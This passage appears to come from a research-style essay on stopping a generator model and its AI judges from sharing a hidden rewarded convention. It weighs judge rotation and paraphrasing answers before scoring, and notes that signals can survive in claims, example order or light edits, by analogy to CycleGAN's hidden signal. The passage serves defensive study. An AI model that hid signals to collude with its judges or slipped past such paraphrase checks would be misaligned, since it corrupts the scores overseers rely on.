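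The judges must not train on this generator's answers, or all four may learn the same bonus and so share the convention. The generator must also be unable to tell which judge is scoring. Developers need several training runs to produce the judges, and rotating them does not fix a weakness they all share, such as the one in Zhou's experiment.

#### Paraphrasing answers before scoring

A separate model could rewrite each answer before the judge reads it. This should stop the judge from rewarding the generator's exact wording, but probably not from rewarding a claim to have checked the work, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. The paraphrase would also keep signals in the choice or order of examples. If the rewriting model always replaces a given phrase with the same new one, a judge that is still training could learn to reward the new phrase.

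The closest evidence comes from CycleGAN, where compressing the map destroyed the hidden signal but smooth changes had little effect. By analogy, a light edit might leave a verbal signal intact. A heavier rewrite could change the answer by introducing or correcting an error, and the generator would then be rewarded based on an answer it had not written.
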